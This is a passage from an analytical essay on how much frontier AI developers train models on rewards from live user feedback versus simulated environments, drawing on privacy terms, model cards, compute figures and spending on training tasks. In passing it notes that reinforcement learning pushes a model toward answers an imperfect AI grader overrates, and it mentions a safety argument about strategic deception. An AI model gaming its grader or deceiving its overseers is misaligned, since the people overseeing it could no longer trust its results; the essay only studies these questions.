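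Five-year storage is poor evidence of online training, because reactions that are years old are of little use in a loop like Composer's. Long storage makes more sense for building example answers, training a reward model, or improving the filters that detect misuse. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for the change was better detection of harmful content, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice*.

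The exclusions are more informative. According to the same news report, the new terms apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people on those plans use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They don't apply to business, government or education customers, or to companies that reach Claude through the API (a direct connection for other companies' software). That last exclusion usually covers a programmer who uses Claude inside another company's editor, so Anthropic can't turn that programmer's reactions into reward unless the contract allows it.

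Privacy pages occasionally reveal something about other rewards. In *How do you use personal data in model training*, Anthropic promises to separate permitted chats from the user's ID before using them. That would make it harder to reward a model when the same person returns a month later, though Anthropic could still use a rating attached to a single chat. The page also describes Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic gives a model written principles, such as choosing the response that best respects privacy. In the published version of this method, the model's choices between answers train a reward model, so the page is decent evidence of rubric reward.

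### System cards and transparency scores

Developers publish a system card or model card with most major releases, and it usually covers safety tests at length but training in only a few sentences. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have almost the same passage on training. According to both, the training data includes information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and the models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The quoted phrase groups users with paid trainers, so it can't be used to separate live-use reward from preference reward. OpenAI may also have reused the text, so the repetition doesn't show that the mix stayed the same.

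OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra's improved alignment partly to changes in how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. These changes could include a better rubric, a new reward model or stricter tests for cheating.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction data, "reinforcement learning data" and human-preference data among the model's post-training data. Google evidently collects human comparisons, but this is slightly weaker evidence than Anthropic's phrase about preference data in reinforcement learning, because some training methods use comparisons directly and never compute a reward. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for the next model, only refers readers back to the Gemini 3 Pro card, so outsiders can't use the two cards to detect a change.

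Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model, describes a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists the training data and methods among the things Anthropic has not disclosed.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, scores companies on how much they disclose. Training data is among the topics they disclose least about. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a 0 for disclosing how it acquires data, because Google replied that it uses "most of these industry methods" without specifying which. But in the same reply Google mentioned human-preference data and tool-use data from post-training, which are relevant to reward. A company can therefore score low on data despite disclosing something about reward, or score high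 with a thorough list of websites that reveals nothing about it.

### Anthropic's share prospectus

A false statement would have the most serious legal consequences in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for a Nasdaq listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a detailed review of the filing, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion on hand and has committed to about $800 billion of computing power.

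Outsiders can infer very little about reward from these sums. Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers, pretrain a model or run reinforcement learning, and a commitment to rent them doesn't determine how much each use will get. Even an exact figure for research spending would combine salaries, failed experiments and several kinds of training. Listings by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai have at least given outsiders a basis for estimating training compute.

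Mowshowitz also blames Fable's "data retention issues", which Anthropic discusses in the filing, for part of its slower growth in the third quarter. A company has to keep a conversation if it wants to turn the user's reaction into a reward later. But companies also keep conversations to investigate misuse, and the legal right to store them doesn't imply the right to train on them.

The most relevant part of the filing may be Anthropic's core business plan, which Mowshowitz describes as "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. If Anthropic succeeds, its own researchers will become a large source of feedback on long, difficult tasks as they accept or reject Claude's experiments every day. The EU summary already allows for training on data from such use. Consumer terms would then be a poor guide to how much reward Anthropic can collect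 from live use.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An outsider with access to the training code could settle most of these questions quickly. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

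Such people could count the attempts that each kind of grader scored in a training run and read the code that combines the scores. They wouldn't need to publish formulas. A statement that live-use reward used 5% to 15% of reinforcement learning compute would be more informative about the reward mix than all the EU summaries together.

It isn't clear that anyone has asked them to do this, and the agreed scopes at OpenAI may not include it. Developers might also redact the mix of rewards because it could help competitors. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because it might accelerate other developers. A developer might still allow a broad range to be published, even if it redacted the exact shares.

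### From permission to reward

If a programmer on a consumer plan gives Claude a thumbs-down because code Claude wrote crashed, Anthropic's terms allow the company to train on the session. But the thumbs-down becomes live-use reward only if Anthropic uses it to score a model's attempts, either directly or through a reward model.

Almost every company with a popular chatbot wants permission to train on chats for some purpose, so permission is weak evidence of live-use reward. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of developers with live-use reward have terms that allow training on consumer chats, and that 80% of other developers do too. Permission would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a probability of 50% to only 54%. The absence of permission would have a ratio of 0.25 (5% divided by 20%), which would lower the same 50% to 20%. Terms and privacy policies are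 therefore more useful for ruling out particular sources of live-use reward, such as API customers, than for showing that a developer uses the sources they permit.

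## What does the share of compute spent on reinforcement learning show?

Outsiders can learn from privacy terms which user reactions a company may train on, but not how much reinforcement learning it does. A few developers have published figures for the compute they spend on it. Compute is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions, and a large training run takes more than 10²⁴ of them. No single reward source can account for a larger share of training compute than reinforcement learning as a whole. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute, for example, scores from users can't account for more than 1%.

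### The published figures

| Model | Published figure | What the figure counts | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.2% | All post-training | All training |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About equal | Reinforcement learning | Pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | More than 10% | All post-training | Pretraining |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | More than 100% | All post-training | Pretraining of its base model |
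| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% | Further training and reinforcement learning together | All the model's compute |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ FLOP | All training | Nothing; it is a total |

The chart for Grok 4 is the only one that isolates reinforcement learning, but it is also the least precise. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, reproduces the chart from xAI's launch video. In it, the block for reinforcement learning has grown to about the size of the block for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

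The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the fullest breakdown of training compute. DeepSeek used 2,664,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour) on pretraining, 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 on post-training. The post-training figure understates how much reinforcement learning contributed to V3, because DeepSeek trained V3 to imitate the reasoning of its R1 models. Those models had learned that reasoning through separate reinforcement learning, which the 5,000 hours evidently leave out.

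A year later, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. Measured against V3's pretraining, that is over 266,000 GPU hours, more than fifty times V3's post-training. However, DeepSeek made V3.2 by pretraining an earlier model on another 0.94 trillion tokens. If it was comparing post-training only with that additional pretraining, 10% would be about 17,000 hours at V3's rate of 180,000 hours per trillion tokens. The larger figure is the more natural reading, since DeepSeek was contrasting itself with open developers that invest too little in post-training.

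DeepSeek's 10% also covers work other than reinforcement learning. The company had specialist models write examples for the final model to imitate. Writing and imitating these examples count as post-training, though neither needs a reward.

Cursor's ratios are much higher. For Composer 1.5, it scaled reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained model, until post-training had used more compute than pretraining, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes 85% of the compute to "additional training and RL". The additional training could be a large part of this. The previous model, Composer 2, had further pretraining on code before reinforcement learning, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The 85% figure would be accurate whether reinforcement learning took 80% of the total compute or 30%.

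Some of the training in Composer 2.5's reinforcement learning run didn't use a reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that tries to use a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model to give the same probabilities without the hint as with it. This corrects a single step in a long attempt.

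Cursor's high share is partly due to starting with an existing general model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and specialising it in programming. Cursor and SpaceXAI are now training a larger model from scratch, including the pretraining, with ten times the total compute. If reinforcement learning used 80% of the compute for Composer 2.5 and uses 40% for the new model, the compute spent on it will have grown fivefold even though its share has halved.

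The best recent disclosure about the general-purpose flagships of 2026 gives total training compute without the share spent on reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites a follow-up message confirming that this total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there notes that because McCandlish wrote "most", Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

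### The same share in dollars and in operations

A ratio also depends on whether the developer is counting money or arithmetic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert one into the other with this formula:

cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

The peak is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait. Their calculation uses 9.89 × 10¹⁴ for the Nvidia H800. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak a run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU hour.

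Denain and Wu assume that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed, which looks reasonable in a rough check against DeepSeek-V3. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to compute the update. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, as *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) explains, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2,664,000 GPU hours, this is about 35% of the H800's ordinary peak, or 23% of its higher peak for the low-precision arithmetic that V3's training used.

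Reinforcement learning has lower utilisation because the model has to generate its attempts, and chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training on it. If a developer spends $1 million on each stage at $2 per GPU hour, each stage gets 500,000 GPU hours, but reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation performs only a fifth as much computation as the other stage at 25%.

| | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
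|---|---|---|
| Spending | $1 million | $1 million |
| GPU hours | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Utilisation | 25% | 5% |
| Operations | 4.5 × 10²³ | 0.9 × 10²³ |

Reinforcement learning accounts for half the spending but uses only a fifth as many operations as the other stage, so it makes up a sixth of total FLOP. If a developer reports equal operations for the two stages, it has probably spent far more on reinforcement learning.

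The size of the correction is unclear even within Denain and Wu's study, which gives a utilisation for reinforcement learning of 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If pretraining runs at 25%, spending half the money on reinforcement learning buys 44% of the operations at 20% utilisation, but only 4% at 1%. DeepSeek's "more than 10%" is a comparison of cost. If it refers to GPU hours, the share in operations could be about 2%, so the figure can't be compared with xAI's chart unless the units of both are known.

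A count of GPU operations leaves out some training costs. For example, Composer 2 practised inside virtual computers that run on CPUs, and Cursor's system can manage hundreds of thousands of them per cluster.

### Experiments and borrowed training

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs, which produce released models, with a company's total spending on research compute, and found that the final runs were only a small part of that spending.

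| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock-market filings, and Epoch AI estimated the cost of their final runs. MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because one video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of its estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%, close to the other two.

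The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A claim such as "half our training compute is reinforcement learning" may therefore describe only a small part of a company's research. If it were true of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, reinforcement learning in those runs would have taken about 5% of research spending. If a laboratory spent the year testing live-use rewards on small models, nearly all of that work would fall under the 90% spent outside final runs, and the share reported for its released model would not include it.

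A company can also benefit from another company's reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. A model trained to imitate those exchanges may pick up habits that Anthropic's rewards produced, but MiniMax's accounts would not include the compute Anthropic used.

### Clues from pretraining loss

Laboratories have recently begun to publish a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If two models have the same loss and one is much more capable, something after pretraining must explain most of the difference.

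In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index, which combines several capability tests (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores came from different test settings, so small gaps between them mean little.

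A gap like this is evidence that post-training had a large effect, but it is a poor guide to how much compute post-training used. Ord found that reinforcement learning gave a modest improvement from Sonnet 3.6 to 3.7 when both models wrote answers of the same length. Most of the gain came from reasoning that was about 30 times longer, which reinforcement learning had made useful. Ord estimates that early reasoning models of this kind cost only about 1% more to train than their base models.

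Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If OpenAI achieved this with much more pretraining compute, reinforcement learning's share could have shrunk while its absolute amount grew, but if better data and algorithms were responsible, the share needn't have changed. The trend from DeepSeek-V3 through Grok 4 is therefore not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning now dominates every flagship.

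Policy could also raise the share. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. That would raise the share at every laboratory that complied, whatever its reward sources.

### Can the share keep rising?

Ord thinks the cheap growth is nearly over. His argument starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show accuracy on a mathematics competition as compute increases 100-fold, one for reinforcement learning and the other for inference (the compute a model uses while answering). Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with the extra inference compute but from about 33% to 66% with the extra reinforcement learning, so the slope was roughly half as steep. Because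 the horizontal axes are logarithmic, half the slope means twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, and reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to go from 20% to 80%. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fits this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Poor returns on reinforcement learning didn't matter while it used little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times that of pretraining. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which no laboratory could afford.

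The efficiency may be low because a task graded only pass or fail gives the model at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that frontier agents may write over a million tokens on a single long task, which would mean they learn less than one bit per million tokens.

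Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is too little data to support the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on charts whose absolute scales OpenAI removed. Ord found a version with relative numbers, so the 100-fold range is fairly reliable, but the slope still comes from one company's early models on one kind of test. Better methods can change the slope. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, an improved algorithm had a slope more than twice as steep as that of the common method it replaced, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the cost.

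Epoch AI accepts that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve results on tasks a model can already solve, but points out that reinforcement learning makes some tasks possible that the model couldn't have done before with any amount of thinking. For those tasks, extra inference can't replace training. Inference also gets cheaper over time. Reaching about 27% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, for about a third of the cost. Across such comparisons, the price of a fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year.

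Epoch AI makes the stronger case about how the slope will change. Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled has held up poorly, since OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster soon after he wrote. Anthropic's totals are harder to interpret. Anthropic advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests large improvements in algorithms, as Epoch AI expected, but some of the gains may have come from longer inference, as Ord expected.

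If Ord is even partly right, developers have a reason to change what they reward instead of just doing more reinforcement learning. A rubric with twenty criteria can give more information than a single pass or fail, and Cursor's hints identify the step where the model went wrong. A customer's verdict on a week of work gives no more information than a unit test, but the customer has already paid for the model to do that work. Lambert said in November 2026 that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for groups without large resources. Feedback on work that customers have funded may therefore become more attractive. A developer could switch to such feedback without changing the share of compute it spends on reinforcement learning.

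### A product with one known factor

How much open-world reward contributes to a model's training depends on two numbers:

open-world share of training = reinforcement learning share × open-world share within reinforcement learning

Compute figures provide at most the first. Three invented developers illustrate the problem.

| Developer | Reinforcement learning share | Open-world share within it | Open-world share of training |
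|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 85% | 0% | 0% |

Developer C spends the largest share of its compute on reinforcement learning but uses no open-world reward. Developers A and B spend very different shares on it but have the same exposure to users and outside events.

Developer C is plausible. DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training budget was probably more than fifty times V3's, and the rewards that *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes are all closed. Automatic rules score reasoning and agent tasks, and a grading model with a rubric for each prompt scores general tasks. DeepSeek calls the rule-based reward "outcome reward", but the outcome is a result inside the training system. Composer 2's main reinforcement learning run took place in simulated Cursor sessions, and Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Where developers have explained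 a large increase in reinforcement learning, closed reward accounts for most or all of it.

That pattern exists because a developer can run more simulated attempts whenever it has spare chips, but gets more live feedback only if customers use the product more. A sudden 20-fold rise in reinforcement learning compute is therefore weak evidence for closed reward. A very small share of compute is more informative because it limits the amount of training on either kind of reward, though even a small amount of training can noticeably change how a model behaves.

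A loop like Cursor's could also be cheap enough to escape notice. Jackson and colleagues report an update about every five hours from "billions of tokens", without an exact count, so an estimate needs some assumptions:

- Each update trains on 5 billion tokens.
- The model has 32 billion active parameters, like Composer 2's base.
- Training takes six operations per active parameter per token.
- The loop runs all year, which makes 1,752 updates.

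One update then takes 6 × 32 billion × 5 billion, or 9.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and a year of updates takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴. This is about half of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, which can serve as an estimate for Kimi K2.5 because the two models have similar numbers of active parameters. With 2 billion tokens per update, the loop would take about a fifth as much compute as pretraining, and with 10 billion it would take about the same amount. Generating the tokens would add a third to the loop's compute, but the developer has to generate them anyway to serve its customers.

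If the base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and accounts for the remaining 15% of Composer 2.5's compute, then the other 85% is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A full year of live updates would use about half as much compute as pretraining, but only about 9% as much as that 85%. A developer that replaced its model every three months would put only a quarter of the year's updates into each model.

The year's updates would cost about $4 million at 25% utilisation and $19 million at 5%, using Denain and Wu's formula and assuming $2 per GPU hour. Both figures are less than half a percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

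## What do environment spending and hiring show?

Compute figures don't show what scored a model's attempts. Spending on training tasks is more direct evidence, because someone has to build a task and a way of grading it before the task can produce a reward. Developers buy many of these tasks from outside suppliers, and some prices and revenues are public. Job advertisements and takeovers also give clues about the people and products that developers want for training.

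### What developers buy

A typical purchase has three parts. The environment is the setting, such as a working copy of a holiday-rental website, and the actions a model can take there. The task is an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The grader is the test or language model that checks the answer. Barber and Denain also describe copies of Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. One copied office program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

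Developers can produce coding tasks largely automatically. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection of such tasks, was built. The process starts with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source projects. Software selects changes that solved a clearly described problem and came with tests, then runs the tests before and after each change. At least one test must fail before the change, every failing test must pass after it, and no other test may break. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting number.

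Other tasks need far more manual work. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) describes troubleshooting tasks from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. For each task, an engineer writes 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system records, hides 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and sets up chat records, monitoring software and a reference repair. Some suppliers simulate a whole company. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that one supplier's simulated companies include large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads.

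The grader determines the reward source. A unit test can check a bug fix, but no program can settle whether a legal analysis missed an important risk, so experts write a rubric that either they or a language model apply. According to 周, Mercor has said that its AI graders agreed with human reviewers 89% of the time on one of its benchmarks. The 11% disagreement matters more in training than in testing, because reinforcement learning will push the model toward any answers that the AI grader overrates.

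### Prices in January 2026

Most of the known prices come from the 18 people who spoke or wrote to Barber and Denain.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000 |
| An exceptionally complex programming task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
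| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

Several interviewees agreed on the price of a task, and two founders independently gave the same multiple for exclusive rights. Only one person gave the $300,000 figure. *The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes by tomwong001, mentions environments that cost more than $1 million each, but this is hearsay.

Website copies are cheap for AI developers. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites for its users. Three hundred copies at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on environments must spend most of it on other things, such as copies of complex products, large numbers of tasks, or the experts who write and grade them.

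### How much do developers spend?

The best-known figure comes from The Information, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, puts Anthropic's actual spending at only tens of millions of dollars a year and forecasts that laboratories' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $20–90 million, that growth would bring Anthropic's spending to between $60 million and $450 million a year.

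Wing VC's low estimate is more believable because the firm had led an investment round in Bespoke Labs and so had a reason to make the market look large. But the firm counted only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Anthropic's billion could also have covered other fields, human experts and work by its own staff.

Suppliers' revenues are the closest thing to a record of actual spending in 2026. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it (about $559 million) from companies that make foundation models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies' finances, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2 billion in June to $3 billion by the end of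 October.

Mercor's revenue is a poor measure of environment spending because the company also sells example answers, rubrics, human grading and tests of finished models. 茄子 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. That total includes payments both to contractors who build tasks with unit tests and to those who rate chatbot answers.

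Halluminate is a smaller supplier that sells only training environments for finance, so its revenue is a more direct measure of environment spending. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports mid-eight-figure annualised revenue and four top US laboratories among the company's customers. If revenue is $50 million and all of it comes from those four laboratories, each pays about $12.5 million a year on average. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. At that average, twelve suppliers would cost Anthropic about $150 million a year.

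This rough calculation suggests that Anthropic's purchases from specialist environment companies are more likely to total hundreds of millions of dollars than tens of millions or billions, although Halluminate may be unusually successful. The total could reach $1 billion if it also included tasks and rubrics from big suppliers such as Mercor and Surge.

Even basic figures for these private companies are uncertain. Kourabi and Patel put the 2024 revenue of Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, at more than $1.4 billion. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that puts it at about $870 million. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates of over $10 billion a year for all training data but says no good statistics exist.

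Published accounts also give little information about environment spending. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' expenses into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for environments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of the year. An environment budget of $500 million over the same six months would equal less than 6% of that expense, small enough to go unnoticed within a broader category.

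Barber and Denain conclude that compute spending is far larger than environment spending, whereas ddkang estimates that human data costs more than compute. Both could be right, because human data includes ratings and example answers as well as environments, and final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. A developer could spend more on human data than on the final run and still spend far more on compute overall.

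### What would a billion dollars buy?

At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. Mechanize, which builds software engineering environments, estimates that developers spend around $2,400 on compute per task during reinforcement learning. On that estimate, training on all the tasks would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion in compute.

The upper figure of $12 billion is hard to believe for Anthropic. It would be two-thirds of the company's compute bill, which was equivalent to about $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, including the chips that serve customers. So if Anthropic spent $1 billion, it probably didn't buy 5 million cheap tasks and train on each one at Mechanize's rate. It may have bought fewer, better tasks, paid extra for exclusive rights, or spent much of the money on environments.

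The $2,400 figure also varies widely between developers. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained V3.2 on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. If its post-training took 266,000 GPU hours, as the more natural reading of its budget implies, the cost was about $530,000 at $2 per GPU hour. Even if all of this went to the coding tasks, DeepSeek would have spent only about $22 on each. DeepSeek gave its budget only as a minimum, so the true figure could be several times higher, but it would probably still be far below $2,400.

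| Average price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute at $2,400 per task | Compute at $22 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion | $110 million |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion | $11 million |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $240 million | $2.2 million |

The last row assumes exclusive rights priced at five times the top of the usual range. Across the rows, the same $1 billion spent on tasks could accompany from about $2 million to $12 billion of compute. An outsider who knew exactly what a developer paid for tasks would therefore still know very little about how much reinforcement learning it did with them.

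Mechanize's estimate is more useful for explaining why developers pay for quality. At $2,400 of compute per task, a developer that trains on a faulty $200 task wastes twelve times the task's price in compute. Mechanize benefits from this argument because it sells expensive tasks, but the argument holds wherever compute per task is high.

Developers also have to keep buying tasks to replace those that have become too easy. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a developer might discard a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A steady budget could therefore be paying for replacements while reinforcement learning stays at the same scale.

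### From purchases to the reward mix

Buying simulated environments is good evidence that a developer uses closed reward. A simulated rental website, for instance, has no real guests or landlords, so a grader inside the training system has to produce the score. Almost every large developer buys or builds such environments, including those that also train on live use. Wing VC lists Cursor, for example, among the companies that run trials with suppliers or build environments themselves. The purchases are therefore almost no evidence for or against a developer also using open-world reward (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

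The size of the budget is just as unhelpful for that question. A developer has to pay for each simulated task used for closed reward, but live-use reward draws on users who rate answers and keep or delete code for free, often while paying for a subscription. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on environments and $3 million on engineers who turn users' reactions into rewards. Live use would account for about 1% of the spending but might supply a tenth or even half of the attempts, in which case spending would greatly understate its share of the reward mix.

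Outcome reward from experiments is easier to see in a developer's spending, because it needs buildings and equipment. Periodic Labs, a start-up that wants to train an AI scientist, is building a large physical laboratory so that experimental results can supply rewards. Its models will test ideas first in simulators, which give closed reward, and then in real experiments. Kourabi and Patel put the cost of a biology experiment at hundreds to thousands of dollars, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. If a developer started running thousands of experiments a month, its spending on materials and robots would be hard to hide. An observer would still need to check that the results train a model, because OpenAI has had GPT-5 propose and revise laboratory procedures with no sign that the results updated its weights.

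A purchased environment may not provide any reward. Developers can use it to test a finished model, or collect successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. An employee at one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. But a founder said that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer imitation, because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run. Suppliers often can't tell which use a customer intends.

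A developer that pays outside suppliers little may still use a lot of closed reward, because it can build its own data and environments. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for human data, partly to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins, and one founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories had recently moved substantially more of this work in-house. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it has less need to pay for imitations of them. According to tomwong001's notes, Chinese developers usually prefer to build their own environments because they find the quality of outside data poor. But Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, so some Chinese developers may also buy from outside suppliers.

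The number of suppliers a lab uses is no better an indicator than the amount it spends. Anthropic often signs exclusive contracts with new environment companies and may want many competing suppliers to bring prices down. OpenAI buys from fewer companies, but Kourabi and Patel believe it spends more on data overall.

A breakdown by grader would be much more useful than a larger or more accurate total. If a developer said that 60% of its purchased tasks used tests, 30% used rubrics and 10% used human comparisons, outsiders would have most of what they want to know about the closed part of the mix. For now, they have to guess the grader from the domain. Coding tasks usually come with tests, and a spreadsheet task can use a reference solution. Kourabi and Patel report that spending on photography, music and design has picked up, which is modest evidence for more rubric and preference reward,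 because a test can't measure whether a song is good. Growth in office work is more ambiguous, because a program can check whether an expense report has the right total, but judging a slide presentation probably takes a rubric.

Data on task length would help assess the safety argument about strategic deception, which depends partly on how long an agent works before it receives its reward. Barber and Denain's interviewees described growing demand for long tasks that span several programs, but didn't say how much of the market these make up. A supplier could publish this data without naming its customers, for example by giving the share of its tasks that take a skilled person less than an hour, a day or a week.

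### How to sort job advertisements

A developer that wants a new kind of reward usually needs people to build it. It is most useful to sort job advertisements by the score the work would help produce, regardless of job title. An advertisement should stay unsorted if its listed duties don't involve a score.

| Duties | Reward source suggested | Other reasons to hire for them |
|---|---|---|
| Build simulated software and automatic checks | Verifier | Benchmarks; example answers |
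| Write criteria for judging professional work | Rubric | Tests of finished models |
| Compare or rate a model's answers | Preference | Tests of finished models |
| Turn users' ratings, edits or return visits into training signals | Live-use | Choosing conversations to use as example answers |
| Run experiments or sales trials that train a model | Outcome | Choosing which product to release |
| Research continual learning | None | The new method might use any reward, or none |

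The last row is easy to get wrong. A researcher who works on continual learning may be trying to update a model without damaging its older skills, and could do all of this with example answers or closed rewards. An engineer who "improves the product with user feedback" is also hard to place unless the duties mention training a model or building a reward.

Reports from January 2026 describe the following hiring at three large developers:

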